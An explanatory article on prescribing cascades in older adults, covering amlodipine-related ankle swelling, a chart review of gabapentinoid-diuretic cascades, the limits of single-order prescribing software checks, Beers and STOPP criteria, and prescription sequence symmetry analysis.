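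The invented patient is unlike most of these veterans, 99% of whom were men. Alpha-1 blockers, which mainly treat enlarged prostates, made up 79% of the urinary drugs, while oxybutynin's class made up 9%. For the 522 women the ratio was 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.26, so a modest cascade in women remains possible. Still, the study is a reason not to assume the link is common. It also suggests that doctors remember a drug the patient already takes when its effect is as obvious as a diuretic's.

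The evidence that oxybutynin causes confusion is mixed. In the review *Cognitive effects of individual anticholinergic drugs*, four studies of oxybutynin found no effect on thinking, while three found impaired memory, reaction time or performance on other tests. *Urinary dysfunction in patients with vascular cognitive impairment* cites a study in which three weeks of oxybutynin had an effect equivalent to ten years of cognitive ageing, and advises against the drug for people whose thinking is already impaired. A doctor at a memory clinic therefore has good reason to suspect oxybutynin but can't assume it is the cause.

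### How remembering the drug changes the diagnosis

When a patient on amlodipine has swollen ankles, clinical trials allow a rough calculation of how likely the drug is to be the cause. *Peripheral edema and headache associated with amlodipine treatment* (Vukadinović, Scholz and colleagues, 2019) combined 22 placebo-controlled trials with 7,226 patients. Swelling occurred in 16.6% of patients on amlodipine and 6.2% of those on placebo. If 6.2% of the patients on amlodipine would have had swelling anyway, the drug caused it in another 10.4%.

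Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising a probability using new information. This example applies it to 10,000 hypothetical patients, of whom 1,000 have recently started amlodipine. The 10% share is invented, but the rates of swelling come from the trials.

| | Recently started amlodipine | Not taking amlodipine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Swelling caused by amlodipine | 104 | 0 | 104 |
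| Swelling from another cause | 62 | 558 | 620 |
| All swelling | 166 | 558 | 724 |

A doctor who sees a patient with swollen ankles and doesn't yet know what drugs she takes should put the probability that amlodipine is the cause at 104 out of 724, or 14%. Once he learns that she recently started amlodipine, only the first column applies, and the probability rises to 104 out of 166, or 63%.

The other diagnoses become less likely. Suppose heart failure accounts for half (also an invented figure) of the swelling that amlodipine doesn't cause. The probability of heart failure falls from 43% to 19% when the doctor takes the new drug into account. That is still high enough to justify an examination and perhaps a scan, but the doctor can lower the dose of amlodipine at the same time.

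A doctor who never thinks of amlodipine as a cause of the swelling in effect gives it a probability of zero, and under Bayes' theorem no later evidence can raise it. A normal heart scan should make him more suspicious of the drug, but he will instead move on to poor circulation in the veins or some other cause on his list.

The figure of 63% depends on the dose. Vukadinović and colleagues found that doses of up to 5 mg doubled the risk of swelling, which implies that the drug causes about half of the cases. At 10 mg the risk was about three times the placebo rate, so the drug's share is about two thirds. *Peripheral edema associated with calcium channel blockers*, an earlier review of the whole class by Makani, Bangalore and colleagues, found swelling in 10.7% of patients on these drugs and 3.2% of those on placebo or another comparison treatment, which would put the drugs' share at 70%.

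But the average age in the trials that Makani and colleagues reviewed was 56. Older people have more heart disease and poorer circulation, so more of them have swollen ankles for other reasons. If the background rate were three times as high as in the amlodipine trials and the drug still added 10.4 percentage points, the drug's share of cases among people taking it would drop to 36%. Even then, the drug would be worth checking, because lowering a dose is easy.

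This calculation needs a comparison group. *Incidence and risk factors of calcium channel blocker–related edema in hypertensive patients* reports swelling in 38.7% of 292 Ethiopian patients, a much higher rate than in the trials. All 292 patients took a calcium channel blocker, so the study has no background rate to subtract and can't show how many cases the drugs caused.

### Stopping and restarting a drug

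Trial averages can't show what caused the swelling in one patient. A more direct test, called dechallenge, is to stop the suspected drug or lower its dose and see whether the symptom improves. If it does, it might have improved anyway, so the doctor can restart the drug and see whether the symptom returns, which is called rechallenge. If it returns, coincidence is much less likely.

If the symptom clears and the original condition stays under control, dechallenge has also removed the need for a second drug.

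The case report *Temporary cognitive impairment related to administration of newly developed anticholinergic medicines* describes a 79-year-old woman who started imidafenacin, a newer bladder drug that also blocks acetylcholine. Within a month, her bladder symptoms improved, but her score on a 30-point dementia scale fell from 26 to 17. Her doctors stopped the drug, and the report describes her impairment as temporary. They could have diagnosed dementia instead, since she had complained of memory loss six months before. She was also taking two sedatives that can affect memory, so it is not certain that imidafenacin caused the decline.

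Patients can improve after a change of treatment for more than one reason. In the trial reported in *The combination of amlodipine/valsartan 5/160 mg produces less peripheral oedema than amlodipine*, 31.1% of patients taking 10 mg of amlodipine had swelling during the first eight weeks. They then switched to 5 mg of amlodipine plus valsartan, a different type of blood-pressure drug, and by week 12 the figure was 14.2%. The lower dose probably helped, and the valsartan may have too. Some of the swelling may also have gone away with time, since the figure fell slightly, from 6.6% to 4.9%, among patients who took the combination throughout.

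If a symptom persists after a patient switches drugs, the original drug may still have caused it, especially if the replacement is too similar. *Pharmacy-led interventions to reverse and prevent prescribing cascades in primary care* describes a patient with swelling who switched from amlodipine to barnidipine. The swelling continued, but barnidipine is a calcium channel blocker of the same type and can cause the same reaction. The patient then switched to losartan, which belongs to a different class, and spironolactone, a diuretic. Even if the swelling had then gone away, it would have been hard to tell whether stopping the calcium channel blocker or starting the diuretic had helped.

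The test is even harder when the symptom is confusion. According to *Urinary dysfunction in patients with vascular cognitive impairment*, drugs like oxybutynin may cause cognitive impairment, and researchers don't know whether it is reversible. If a patient's memory doesn't recover after she stops the drug, she may have dementia, the drug may have done lasting damage, or the doctor may not have waited long enough.

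Restarting a drug gives better evidence, but it is often hard to justify. Few doctors would give oxybutynin again to a patient who had become confused on it just to confirm the cause. Someone whose ankle swelling improves on a lower dose of amlodipine would have little reason to go back to 10 mg. Doctors therefore usually have to judge the cause from timing, plausibility and what happened when the patient stopped the drug.

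### What doctors recorded about 120 veterans

The best evidence on whether doctors overlook a drug as the cause of a symptom comes from a different cascade. Gabapentin and pregabalin (gabapentinoids) are widely used for nerve pain, and 7 to 10% of patients who take them develop swelling. For *Decision-Making and Downstream Outcomes of the Gabapentinoid-Diuretic Prescribing Cascade*, Growdon, Tjota and colleagues (2025) read the records of 120 US veterans who had started a gabapentinoid and then a loop diuretic.

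The veterans came from a group of 1,981 patients aged 66 or over who started the diuretic within six months of starting the gabapentinoid, between 2013 and 2019. To rule out some common causes of swelling, Growdon and colleagues chose people with no diagnosis code for heart failure, chronic kidney disease, liver disease or poor circulation in the veins in the year before starting the gabapentinoid. They sampled at random but included extra patients with dementia, to find out whether doctors treated those patients differently.

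They read 200 records and excluded 80 in which a cascade was unlikely or could not be judged. In some, the diuretic might not have been new. In others, nobody had recorded any swelling, or the patient had stopped the gabapentinoid at least 30 days before starting the diuretic. The remaining 120 patients had an average age of 74, and all but four were men. Most (106) took at least five long-term medicines.

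Reviewers used a standard form to go through every clinical note from 30 days before the diuretic to 60 days after it. Before dividing up the work, they checked that they agreed on the main items. In 73 of the 120 cases, the clinician had recorded at least one possible cause of the swelling, and sometimes several.

| Possible cause recorded | Patients |
|---|---|
| Heart failure | 47 |
| Venous stasis (blood pooling in the leg veins) | 16 |
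| Side effect of another drug | 11 |
| Blood clot in a deep vein | 7 |
| Side effect of the gabapentinoid | 4 |
| Other | 18 |

In the month before the diuretic, clinicians changed the gabapentinoid treatment of only eight patients, and they raised the dose for five of them. One patient stopped the drug, one took a lower dose and one switched from gabapentin to pregabalin, which can cause the same swelling. Meanwhile, 22 patients had a heart ultrasound and five had a leg ultrasound.

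These results support the premise that doctors leave out the existing drug, at least for gabapentinoids. They also suggest that doctors' knowledge of a reaction matters. Seven clinicians considered a calcium channel blocker as the cause, and five of their patients stopped taking it. Growdon and colleagues think this may be because doctors have had longer to learn about that reaction. It has also received more attention from researchers, with calcium channel blockers as the index drug in 13 of the 49 cascades covered by *Research on prescribing cascades*.

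The choices were mostly reasonable, given what the clinicians considered. Heart failure is a serious diagnosis to miss in an older patient, and nearly all the clinicians (116 of 120) recorded a reason for the diuretic. For 72 patients, the person who prescribed the diuretic was not the one who had prescribed the gabapentinoid. This fits the interviews in *Patient and provider perspectives on the development and resolution of prescribing cascades*, in which patients, caregivers and clinicians knew different amounts about the drugs, disagreed about who was responsible for decisions and did not always have the information they needed.

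A man in his sixties took gabapentin for nerve pain after chemotherapy. His legs swelled, and a heart scan was normal. His clinicians later switched him to pregabalin because the pain continued. The swelling got worse, and an ultrasound of his legs was also normal. The two normal scans made causes other than the drugs less likely, but he still received furosemide, a diuretic. Within two days he felt lightheaded and unsteady, which improved when he stopped taking the diuretic.

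The study can't show how often doctors in general recognise the reaction, because it included only patients who were prescribed a loop diuretic. If a doctor spotted the reaction and stopped the gabapentinoid without adding a diuretic, the patient would not have been in the sample. The same requirement explains why every physician in the study prescribed a loop diuretic, even those who suspected the gabapentinoid. UCSF, the university where several of the researchers work, stressed this result in its announcement. Some clinicians may also have considered the gabapentinoid as a cause without writing it down.

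The announcement also states that none of the veterans had heart failure or venous stasis in the year before they started the gabapentinoid. But Growdon and colleagues found heart failure mentioned in the notes or problem lists of 12 patients who had no diagnosis code for it, so a diuretic may have been the right treatment for some of them.

### Harm within 60 days

Within 60 days of starting the diuretic, 28 of the 120 veterans (23%) had at least one problem that it might have caused. Nine had worsening kidney function, seven had a drop in blood pressure when they stood up, six had abnormal blood levels of salts such as potassium, and five fell. Six veterans went to an emergency department or were hospitalized because of such problems. Four veterans had to urinate more often, the symptom that led to the oxybutynin prescription in the invented case.

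The reviewers used a World Health Organization scale to rate how likely the diuretic was to have caused each of the 37 events. They rated it a probable cause of 10 and a possible cause of 25. The lightheaded man's reaction counted as probable because it improved when he stopped furosemide and had no other likely explanation. Another man fell after starting furosemide, but he also had Parkinson's disease and back pain and took several other drugs, so the reviewers rated the diuretic only a possible cause.

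Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of the 28 patients would have had problems anyway. Older people with several illnesses often fall or have changes in kidney function. As a hypothetical example, if 18 out of 120 similar veterans would have had such an event in two months without a diuretic, the diuretic would account for only 10 of the 28 cases. The WHO ratings help with individual patients, but they depend on the reviewers' judgement.

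It is still unclear whether the gabapentinoid caused the swelling and whether the diuretic caused the later harm. A useful study would compare patients who took a diuretic for the swelling with patients who reduced or stopped the gabapentinoid instead. The two groups would have to be alike in other respects, because doctors may prescribe diuretics to the patients they think are most likely to have heart failure, and those patients have a higher risk of kidney trouble whatever they take.

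Other research also supports the premise that each new drug adds a risk. *Exploring perceived barriers, facilitators, and team roles in addressing prescribing cascades* cites studies linking cascades to hip fractures, hospital visits and a lower quality of life. It is unclear how much harm a cascade adds for a typical patient. Growdon and colleagues found no clear evidence that patients with dementia fared worse overall. More of them went to an emergency department or hospital (four of 34, compared with two of 86), but the numbers are too small for a firm conclusion.

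### When the prescriber accepts the trade-off

Some cascades are intentional. For three of the 120 veterans, the recorded reason for the diuretic was swelling caused by the gabapentinoid. Some of the men with heart failure in the study of urinary drugs may also have had intentional cascades, since a doctor could knowingly add a bladder drug so that a patient can keep taking the diuretic he needs. McCarthy and colleagues accept that a prescriber may reasonably start or continue even a cascade on the ThinkCascades list after weighing the evidence, the alternatives and the patient's preferences.

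The argument about overlooked causes doesn't apply to these prescribers, because they have considered the existing drug. By the standard in *A-I-D for cascades*, their prescribing is appropriate only if they also assess the alternatives and decide with the patient that the second drug is the best option.

A trade-off can also stop making sense later. One of the veterans, a man in his eighties with dementia, took gabapentin for diabetic nerve pain. A clinician at a geriatrics clinic saw swelling in his legs and hands and suspected the drug. The clinician recommended gradually withdrawing it but started furosemide, a diuretic, at the same time. By the fifth month the swelling had almost gone and he had stopped gabapentin, but he was still taking furosemide. Because the two changes overlapped, nobody could tell which had helped. If gabapentin had caused the swelling, he may no longer have needed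 the diuretic.

A reasonable prescription can also depend on an earlier, doubtful one. Another veteran, in his seventies, received furosemide for leg swelling after starting gabapentin. His potassium then fell, and his clinicians added a supplement. McCarthy and colleagues left this pairing of a diuretic and potassium out of ThinkCascades because it is usually intentional and appropriate when the patient can't stop the diuretic. This man may well have needed furosemide, because a scan had shown a form of heart failure. But if gabapentin had caused the swelling, he might have needed neither the furosemide nor the potassium.

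Even when combining amlodipine and furosemide is a well-judged trade-off, it can mislead the next prescriber if the first doctor doesn't record the reason, because the medication list shows only the two drugs. If the doctor adds "for swelling caused by amlodipine, stop if the amlodipine dose falls", a colleague who later hears that the patient has bladder problems will know to consider the furosemide first.

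## What a check on one prescription can and cannot see

Prescribing software checks each order before it reaches the pharmacy, so it would have run at least four rounds of checks on the orders for the woman who started on amlodipine and was eventually prescribed donepezil too. Most of these checks would have raised no alert, partly for practical reasons such as missing data, but also for a logical reason that would remain even if the software worked perfectly.

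### The check as a function

A single-order check has two inputs, the new order and the patient's current record. Call them o and r. The order gives a drug, a dose and a quantity. The record gives the patient's age, current medicines, allergies, diagnoses and recent test results. The check is a function f that turns these inputs into one of two results:

f(o, r) = alert or no alert

In an interaction check, for example, f gives an alert if the drug in o and any drug in r form a pair on a stored list. An allergy check takes more steps because the software must look up the drug's ingredients and each ingredient's chemical class before comparing them with the patient's allergies.

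*A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task in much the same way. The inputs are the patient's information and a list of drugs. The outputs are the problems found and the "information gaps", which are facts that the check needs but the record lacks. For example, a rule may require a lower dose for patients with poor kidney function, but the record may contain no kidney test. A check that can answer only "alert" or "no alert" then has to assume that the patient's kidney function is either poor or normal.

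### Four orders and five checks

The next table shows how the five common checks would handle the woman's four orders. It assumes she has no allergies, her kidneys work well enough for all four drugs, and each doctor chose a usual dose. Drug databases list different interactions, so some results would depend on the database used.

| Check | Amlodipine | Furosemide | Oxybutynin | Donepezil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
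| Dose | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Allergy | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Duplication | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Interaction | Pass | Pass, or a minor warning that both drugs lower blood pressure | Pass | Probable alert, because oxybutynin and donepezil have opposing effects |
| Contraindication | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass, unless the software also rechecks her older drugs |

The dose check passes 10 mg of amlodipine because many patients take that much, even though swelling is more common at 10 mg than at 5 mg. The duplication check passes all four drugs because each belongs to a different class. If the interaction check warns about amlodipine and furosemide, the warning is about low blood pressure. The doctor might respond by measuring her blood pressure, which would not explain why her ankles are swollen.

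Furosemide and oxybutynin also pass the check, although the furosemide probably led to the oxybutynin prescription. Furosemide fills the bladder faster and oxybutynin relaxes it, so the combination looks like sensible treatment, and there is no obvious reason to put it on a list of dangerous pairs.

The contraindication check comes close to catching the problem at the last step. By then the memory clinic has recorded Alzheimer's disease, which is a good reason to avoid oxybutynin. But the new order is for donepezil, which suits the diagnosis. To catch the oxybutynin, the software would have to recheck her existing drugs whenever a doctor adds a diagnosis.

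The remaining alert, about opposing drugs, appears only when a doctor orders the fourth drug, and it names just two of the four. The doctor could clear it by replacing oxybutynin with a bladder drug that doesn't block acetylcholine. The software would then show no further alerts, but the patient would still take four drugs, three of them because of amlodipine.

### Two patients with the same record

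Suppose that Mrs Allen and Mrs Brown are both 78 and take 10 mg of amlodipine for high blood pressure, their only diagnosis. Their ankles swell, and their doctors order the same dose of furosemide. Amlodipine has caused Mrs Allen's swelling. Mrs Brown has undiagnosed early heart failure, and furosemide is a good treatment for her.

The order o and the record r are the same for both women, so the function f gives the same result for both. An alert would be a false alarm for Mrs Brown, and no alert would miss Mrs Allen's cascade. Writing a better f can't fix this, because the two cases differ in the cause of the swelling, which is in neither o nor r.

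No check can distinguish two cases that give it the same inputs. This includes a language model that receives the same order and the same record for both women. Adding randomness doesn't help, because the check would still be equally likely to raise an alert for either woman.

The records only have to match in the fields that the check uses, so the argument still applies to real patients, whose records are never identical. Mrs Brown may have told her doctor that she wakes at night short of breath, a common sign of heart failure, and he may have written it in his notes. If the check reads only drug names and diagnosis codes, that note makes no difference to f. When Zhu and colleagues tested a hospital's rule-based system, it missed every problem that involved a special population, such as frail patients. They explain that such facts are rarely in coded fields and are usually in notes and laboratory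 reports.

The sequence of two prescriptions may not be enough to identify a cascade. Pstrągowski and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers read the records of 64 patients, all flagged because a loop diuretic had followed a calcium channel blocker. In 35 of them, the diuretic was for swelling caused by the calcium channel blocker. A monitor that used only this sequence would have to either flag all 64 patients and be wrong about 29, or flag none and miss 35. A single-order check has even less information because it doesn't use the sequence.

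The check cannot distinguish Mrs Allen from Mrs Brown, but an alert can usefully prompt both doctors to consider whether amlodipine is causing the swelling. Mrs Allen's doctor might then lower the dose, and Mrs Brown's doctor might examine her and find signs of heart failure. Whether such an alert is worth having depends on how many other patients would trigger it.

### Inputs that would help

Each extra input can separate patients who previously looked the same. The table lists four inputs that would help with a calcium channel blocker and a diuretic.

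| Added input | What it helps to separate | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The reason for the diuretic | Treatment of swelling from treatment of high blood pressure | Why the patient has swelling |
| The dates of both prescriptions and of the first swelling | Swelling that began before amlodipine from swelling that began after it | Whether heart failure happened to begin after amlodipine |
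| A heart scan and blood tests | Heart failure from many other causes | Whether the cause is the drug, the leg veins or something else |
| What happened after a lower dose of amlodipine | Swelling caused by the drug from most other swelling | Whether the swelling would have improved anyway |

The reason for the order is probably the easiest of these to collect, because a doctor can choose it from a short menu. It would remove most patients who take the diuretic for blood pressure. However, it records only what the doctor believes, so a mistaken suspicion of heart failure would make Mrs Allen's record look even more like Mrs Brown's.

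If the software has dates, it can apply history rules, which can identify swelling that began too early for amlodipine to have caused it. But those rules wouldn't tell these two women apart if both had started amlodipine ten weeks earlier.

The most informative inputs tend to arrive after the check has run. In the invented case, the doctor ordered the heart scan and the furosemide at the same visit, so the check ran before anyone had a scan result. A single-order check runs only when there is an order, so it did not run again when the scan came back normal. Rerunning it when results arrive, or when the patient asks for a renewal, would use that evidence. The patient's response to a lower dose of amlodipine is better evidence, but it exists only if a doctor has already suspected the drug and reduced the dose.

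A check could also report what information is missing, as Zhu and colleagues propose for kidney tests. When a doctor orders furosemide for a patient on amlodipine without giving a reason, the software could ask for one. Mrs Allen's and Mrs Brown's doctors would both get this question, and they might give different answers even though the patients' records did not differ.

### Why banning the pair fails

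Calcium channel blockers and diuretics are commonly combined to treat high blood pressure, so the simplest fix, adding them to the list of forbidden pairs, would also flag ordinary treatment.

Suppose 1,000 patients on a calcium channel blocker start a diuretic, 800 of them for high blood pressure, 120 for heart failure and 80 for swelling that the calcium channel blocker caused. A rule banning this combination would stop all 80 cascades, including any that a doctor had good reason to start, but it would also deny a suitable drug to the other 920 patients. If the same rule issued an alert instead, its positive predictive value would be 8%.

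A narrower rule that flagged loop diuretics, such as furosemide, but ignored thiazides would avoid many of the false alarms, because doctors more often use thiazides for high blood pressure. The 64 patients in the chart review had all received a loop diuretic, and 55% of them had a true cascade. That would be a reasonable rate for an alert but too low to justify a ban, because some patients, including Mrs Brown, need the drug.

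Bans work best for drug combinations that are almost never right, whatever the reason for prescribing them. Few cascades involve such combinations, because most marker drugs are standard treatments for the condition that the side effect resembles.

### What Beers and STOPP cover

Experts have also written longer lists of risky prescribing in older people, and software designers can turn many of their entries into checks. The two best known lists, the Beers criteria from the American Geriatrics Society and the European STOPP criteria, were last updated in 2023.

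*American Geriatrics Society 2023 updated AGS Beers Criteria®* (2023) covers one familiar cascade in its list of drugs that older people should generally avoid. The expert panel recommends against using benztropine or trihexyphenidyl, which block acetylcholine, to prevent or treat movement problems caused by antipsychotics. This entry is easy to program because the panel advises older people to avoid both drugs anyway, so software can raise an alert from the drug's name without knowing why the doctor ordered it.

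The same list includes drugs involved in other cascades, such as benzodiazepines, sleeping drugs called Z-drugs, and meclizine, an older antihistamine that doctors use for vertigo. An alert on one of these can interrupt a cascade without identifying it. If an antidepressant keeps a patient awake and her doctor orders a Z-drug, the alert will be about falls and confusion. The doctor may then choose another sleeping drug without reconsidering the antidepressant. The list also includes some heart and blood-pressure drugs, but not amlodipine or furosemide.

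STOPP is more detailed. *STOPP/START criteria for potentially inappropriate prescribing in older people* (O'Mahony, Cherubini and colleagues, 2023) lists 133 criteria for drugs that may be inappropriate, which a panel of 11 physicians from eight European countries agreed on. Another 57 criteria, called START, cover useful drugs that doctors may have left out. The next table matches the nine ThinkCascades pairs with related criteria, using the wording in *STOPP-START v.3* (O'Mahony, 2023).

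| ThinkCascades pair | A related STOPP criterion |
|---|---|
| Calcium channel blocker, then diuretic | Loop diuretic for ankle swelling without evidence of heart, liver or kidney disease |
| Diuretic, then bladder drug | Loop diuretic for high blood pressure in a patient with urinary incontinence |
| Antipsychotic, then Parkinson's drug | Levodopa or similar drugs for movement problems caused by antipsychotics |
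| Benzodiazepine, then dementia drug | Benzodiazepine for four weeks or more |
| Benzodiazepine, then antipsychotic | Benzodiazepine for four weeks or more, with a warning about withdrawal if the patient stops abruptly |
| SSRI or SNRI, then sleeping drug | Z-drug for insomnia for two weeks or more |
| NSAID, then blood-pressure drug | NSAID in a patient whose blood pressure is consistently above 170 systolic or 100 diastolic |
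| Bladder drug, then dementia drug | Bladder drug that blocks acetylcholine in a patient with dementia or long-term cognitive impairment |
| Alpha-1 blocker, then vertigo drug | Alpha-1 blocker in a patient who has fainted or whose blood pressure drops on standing |

In the table, only the levodopa criterion names both drugs in a cascade. It is also the only one that includes the term, in its description of the combination as an "inappropriate prescribing cascade to be avoided". A separate criterion covers benztropine-like drugs for the same symptoms. The others pair a drug with a condition, a reason or a length of treatment, so they could catch a cascade only through one of its drugs.

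The criterion most relevant to the invented patient, on ankle swelling, doesn't mention calcium channel blockers. It would apply once her heart scan was normal, if her liver and kidneys were healthy. But the alternative it lists is raising the legs or wearing compression stockings. A doctor could follow it by stopping the furosemide and still leave the amlodipine at 10 mg. That would spare her the later drugs, but her ankles might needlessly stay swollen.

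The criterion on incontinence fits her less well because it concerns loop diuretics for high blood pressure, and she takes furosemide for swelling. If her record gives no reason for the furosemide, software might mistakenly treat it as a blood pressure treatment and raise an alert, which would be helpful in her case.

The marker drug can even switch an alert off. Suppose an NSAID raises a man's blood pressure to 175, above the STOPP limit of 170. His doctor adds a blood-pressure drug, and the reading falls to 150. A check based on his current blood pressure will no longer flag the NSAID, although he still takes it and now takes a second drug because of it.

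O'Mahony and colleagues report that the STOPP panel also considered, but rejected, a criterion on SNRI antidepressants in patients with chronic insomnia, which would have come closer to covering the sleeping-drug cascade. Experts who rate cascades don't always choose the same problems as experts who rate individual drugs.

### From written criteria to software

A prescribing criterion can be clear to a doctor but hard to program. The Beers panel calls its criteria "a blunt instrument" and warns that electronic data may lack diagnoses, laboratory results or the purpose of a prescription. According to Pstrągowski and colleagues, dispensing records are enough to apply criteria about interactions, duplicates and length of treatment, but criteria that depend on a diagnosis, a test result or the reason for the drug also require clinical records.

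Missing data also limits researchers. *Impact of potentially inappropriate psychotropic medicines on falls among older adults*, a study of 23 Australian care homes, applied only the Beers entries on drugs that act on the brain and nervous system, because many of the others needed diagnoses or laboratory values that the researchers didn't have.

The wording of a rule can also vary. Dalleur, Sibille and colleagues (2025), in *Improving usability of the STOPP/START version 3 criteria*, compared the two official files of the STOPP criteria and found differences in 49 of the 133. They thought 17 could change how people apply the criteria. For example, anticoagulant treatment after a first blood clot in the lung is listed as potentially inappropriate beyond 12 months in one file and beyond six months in the other. Two hospitals could both program "STOPP version 3" and get different results for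 a patient in her ninth month of treatment.

### Errors that rule checks find

Single-order checks are still useful for the errors they were built to catch, which are visible in the order and the record. People miss many of those. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, the researchers asked five questions about each of 100 sets of inpatient records and prescriptions from one hospital. The questions covered the reason for the drugs, dose, contraindications, special populations and interactions. A senior pharmacist with more than ten years' experience answered all 500 from memory, then went through them again using a drug knowledge base and identified 37 problems.

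| | Problems found, out of 37 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist working from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Hospital's rule-based system | 25 | 23 |

Zhu and colleagues report that the rule-based system had a sensitivity of 67.6%, compared with 45.9% for an experienced pharmacist working from memory. That works out to eight more problems found by the system. Its positive predictive value was 52.1%.

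The test was small, and one person decided what counted as a problem, using a knowledge base the researchers had built. The pharmacist's perfect record on false alarms is less impressive because the same pharmacist later marked the answers. The result is still plausible, because software can look up every dose limit and interaction each time, and no person can remember them all.

Some dangerous drug combinations are especially hard for a person to remember because no pair of drugs in them looks alarming. Pstrągowski and colleagues cite a study of 487,372 people on blood-pressure drugs. People who took a diuretic with either an ACE inhibitor or an angiotensin receptor blocker, two related types of blood-pressure drug, had a 31% higher rate of acute kidney injury when they added an NSAID. In the first 30 days, the rate was 82% higher. The two-drug combinations did not carry the same excess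 risk. A check that tests only pairs could miss this, but a rule for all three drugs is easy to write and doesn't require knowing why the patient takes each one. The rule works only if all three are in the record, and the NSAID may be missing because patients often buy NSAIDs themselves.

It is harder to show that checks prevent harm. O’Mahony and colleagues cite a review of 18 kinds of software-supported intervention for older people. The software clearly improved prescribing, but its effect on patients' health was uncertain. In OPERAM, a trial with 2,008 hospital patients who had several illnesses, a doctor and a pharmacist used STOPP/START software to review the drugs of patients in the intervention group. The reviews reduced inappropriate prescribing, but over the next year 21.9% of these patients had a drug-related hospital admission, compared with 22.4% of those who received usual care.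 Pstrągowski and colleagues give a hazard ratio of 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.77 to 1.17, so the trial is compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm.

National figures are also inconclusive. HealthDay's *Polypharmacy of Prescription Medications Increased for U.S. Older Adults* (2026) summarises surveys of 4,940 Americans aged 62 to 85. The share taking a combination with a potentially major interaction fell from 25.7% in 2015–2016 to 22.3% in 2021–2023, even though polypharmacy with prescription drugs became more common. Interaction alerts may have contributed to the fall, but combinations that included opioids or benzodiazepines became rarer, and doctors had other reasons to prescribe fewer of those drugs.

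### When doctors override an alert

An override happens when a prescriber sees an alert and continues with the order anyway. This can be the right decision, because a doctor can sometimes judge what a patient needs better than the software can. For example, some patients with both heart disease and an irregular heartbeat need an anticoagulant and an antiplatelet drug together, despite the risk of bleeding.

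The danger is alert fatigue, in which people who see many unhelpful alerts begin to dismiss them without thinking. Interaction checks can easily produce enough alerts to cause this. Pstrągowski and colleagues cite a study of 404 older hospital patients with heart disease, who took an average of 11.6 drugs each. The screening software rated at least one potential interaction as severe in 77.5% of them. If doctors get severe warnings for that many of their patients, they stop treating the warnings as a reason to pause.

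Trials of STOPP/START software give some idea of how often doctors reject its advice and how often they are right to do so. They tested recommendations from a review of all the patient's drugs, so the figures may differ for alerts that appear while a doctor writes an order.

In SENATOR, a trial in several hospitals, doctors acted on only about 15% of the software's recommendations. An analysis of OPERAM, another trial, found that more than half of its software's recommendations were not clinically relevant to the patient, so a doctor who accepted all of them would have made many pointless changes. If the software in SENATOR was about as accurate, doctors were right to ignore much of its advice, but 15% is low enough to suggest that they also ignored some they should have taken.

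In OPERAM, about 62% of the patients who had any recommendations had at least one carried out. This isn't directly comparable with SENATOR's much lower figure, which counts recommendations instead of patients. A patient whose doctor followed one of five recommendations would count as a success in OPERAM but as a 20% success rate in SENATOR.

A prescriber could have justified overriding nearly half of the alerts from the rule-based system that Zhu and colleagues tested. But they would have had to check each alert to know which ones, and people stop checking when they are tired of alerts.

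How the advice reaches the doctor seems to matter a great deal. In an earlier trial at a single hospital, a physician explained the STOPP and START recommendations to the treating doctors in person, and they followed 81% of the STOPP recommendations and 87% of the START ones. The physician could discuss the patient with them and defend the advice, which a pop-up window can't do. This is slow, though. The review in OPERAM took a doctor and a pharmacist about 97 minutes per patient.

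An alert about amlodipine and furosemide would join this queue. If it appeared for every patient on both drugs, including those with known heart failure, doctors, including Mrs Allen's, would soon learn to dismiss it. They would see it less often and have more reason to read it if it appeared only when the record showed new swelling and no heart failure.

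## Finding cascades in the prescription records of whole populations

Single-order checks ignore the dates of a patient's earlier prescriptions. With records from enough people, researchers can use those dates to test whether one drug tends to lead to another. The standard method is prescription sequence symmetry analysis, which Growdon and colleagues used in their study of diuretics and urinary drugs. It requires only a patient identifier and the name and date of each prescription, with no record of diagnoses or symptoms. Jesper Hallas, a Danish researcher, introduced the method in 1996 to investigate whether heart and blood-pressure drugs cause depression.

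### Counting which drug came first

The analysis includes only people who started both drugs for the first time within a set period of each other, usually a year. Hallas, Wang and colleagues (2018) illustrate the analysis with thiazide diuretics and antidepressants in *Hypothesis-free screening of large administrative databases for unsuspected drug-outcome associations*. If thiazides don't affect mood, people who start both drugs should be equally likely to start either one first. If thiazides cause depression, more people will start the thiazide first.

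*The performance of sequence symmetry analysis as a tool for post-market surveillance* simulates a case where starting one drug has no effect on starting the other. Of a million simulated people, 20% start drug A and 20% start drug B, all on random dates. By chance, 4% (40,000 people) start both, with about 20,000 in each order.

The crude sequence ratio compares the two groups:

crude ratio = number who start the index drug first / number who start the marker drug first

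This design removes the influence of any patient trait that stays the same throughout the period. Women may be more likely than men to start both drugs, but a patient's sex doesn't change between prescriptions, so it can't predict which drug comes first, as Growdon and colleagues point out. Researchers who compare users of a drug with non-users have to measure such traits and adjust for them.

### Correcting for prescribing trends

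Changes in doctors' prescribing habits can also make one order more common. If doctors prescribe the marker drug more often every year, more people will start it after the index drug than before it, even if the two prescriptions are unrelated.

Hendrix, Yasar and colleagues (2024), in *Prescription Sequence Symmetry Analysis (PSSA) to assess prescribing cascades*, set out the usual correction. For each day of the study, the researcher multiplies the number of people who started the index drug that day by the number in the whole population who started the marker drug later. She adds up these products, then divides by the same sum calculated with everyone who started the marker drug, before or after. The result, P, is the probability that the marker drug would come second if the two drugs were unrelated. The remaining steps are short:

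expected ratio = P / (1 − P)

adjusted sequence ratio = crude ratio / expected ratio

Suppose 300 people started both drugs, 200 of them starting with the index drug and 100 with the marker drug. The crude ratio is 2. For simplicity, suppose they all started the index drug on the same day. In the whole population, 10,000 people started the marker drug in the year before that day and 10,400 in the year after. Then P is 10,400 out of 20,400, or 51%, and the expected ratio is 1.04. The adjusted sequence ratio is 2 / 1.04, or about 1.92. Researchers treat this ratio as a signal of a possible cascade if its confidence interval lies entirely above 1.

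### Choosing the drugs and the period

Researchers count a prescription as new only if the patient's records show none of that drug for a set period beforehand. Hendrix and colleagues suggest 12 months for the Netherlands, because pharmacies there sometimes dispense six months' supply at once, so a shorter period could make an existing user look like a new one.

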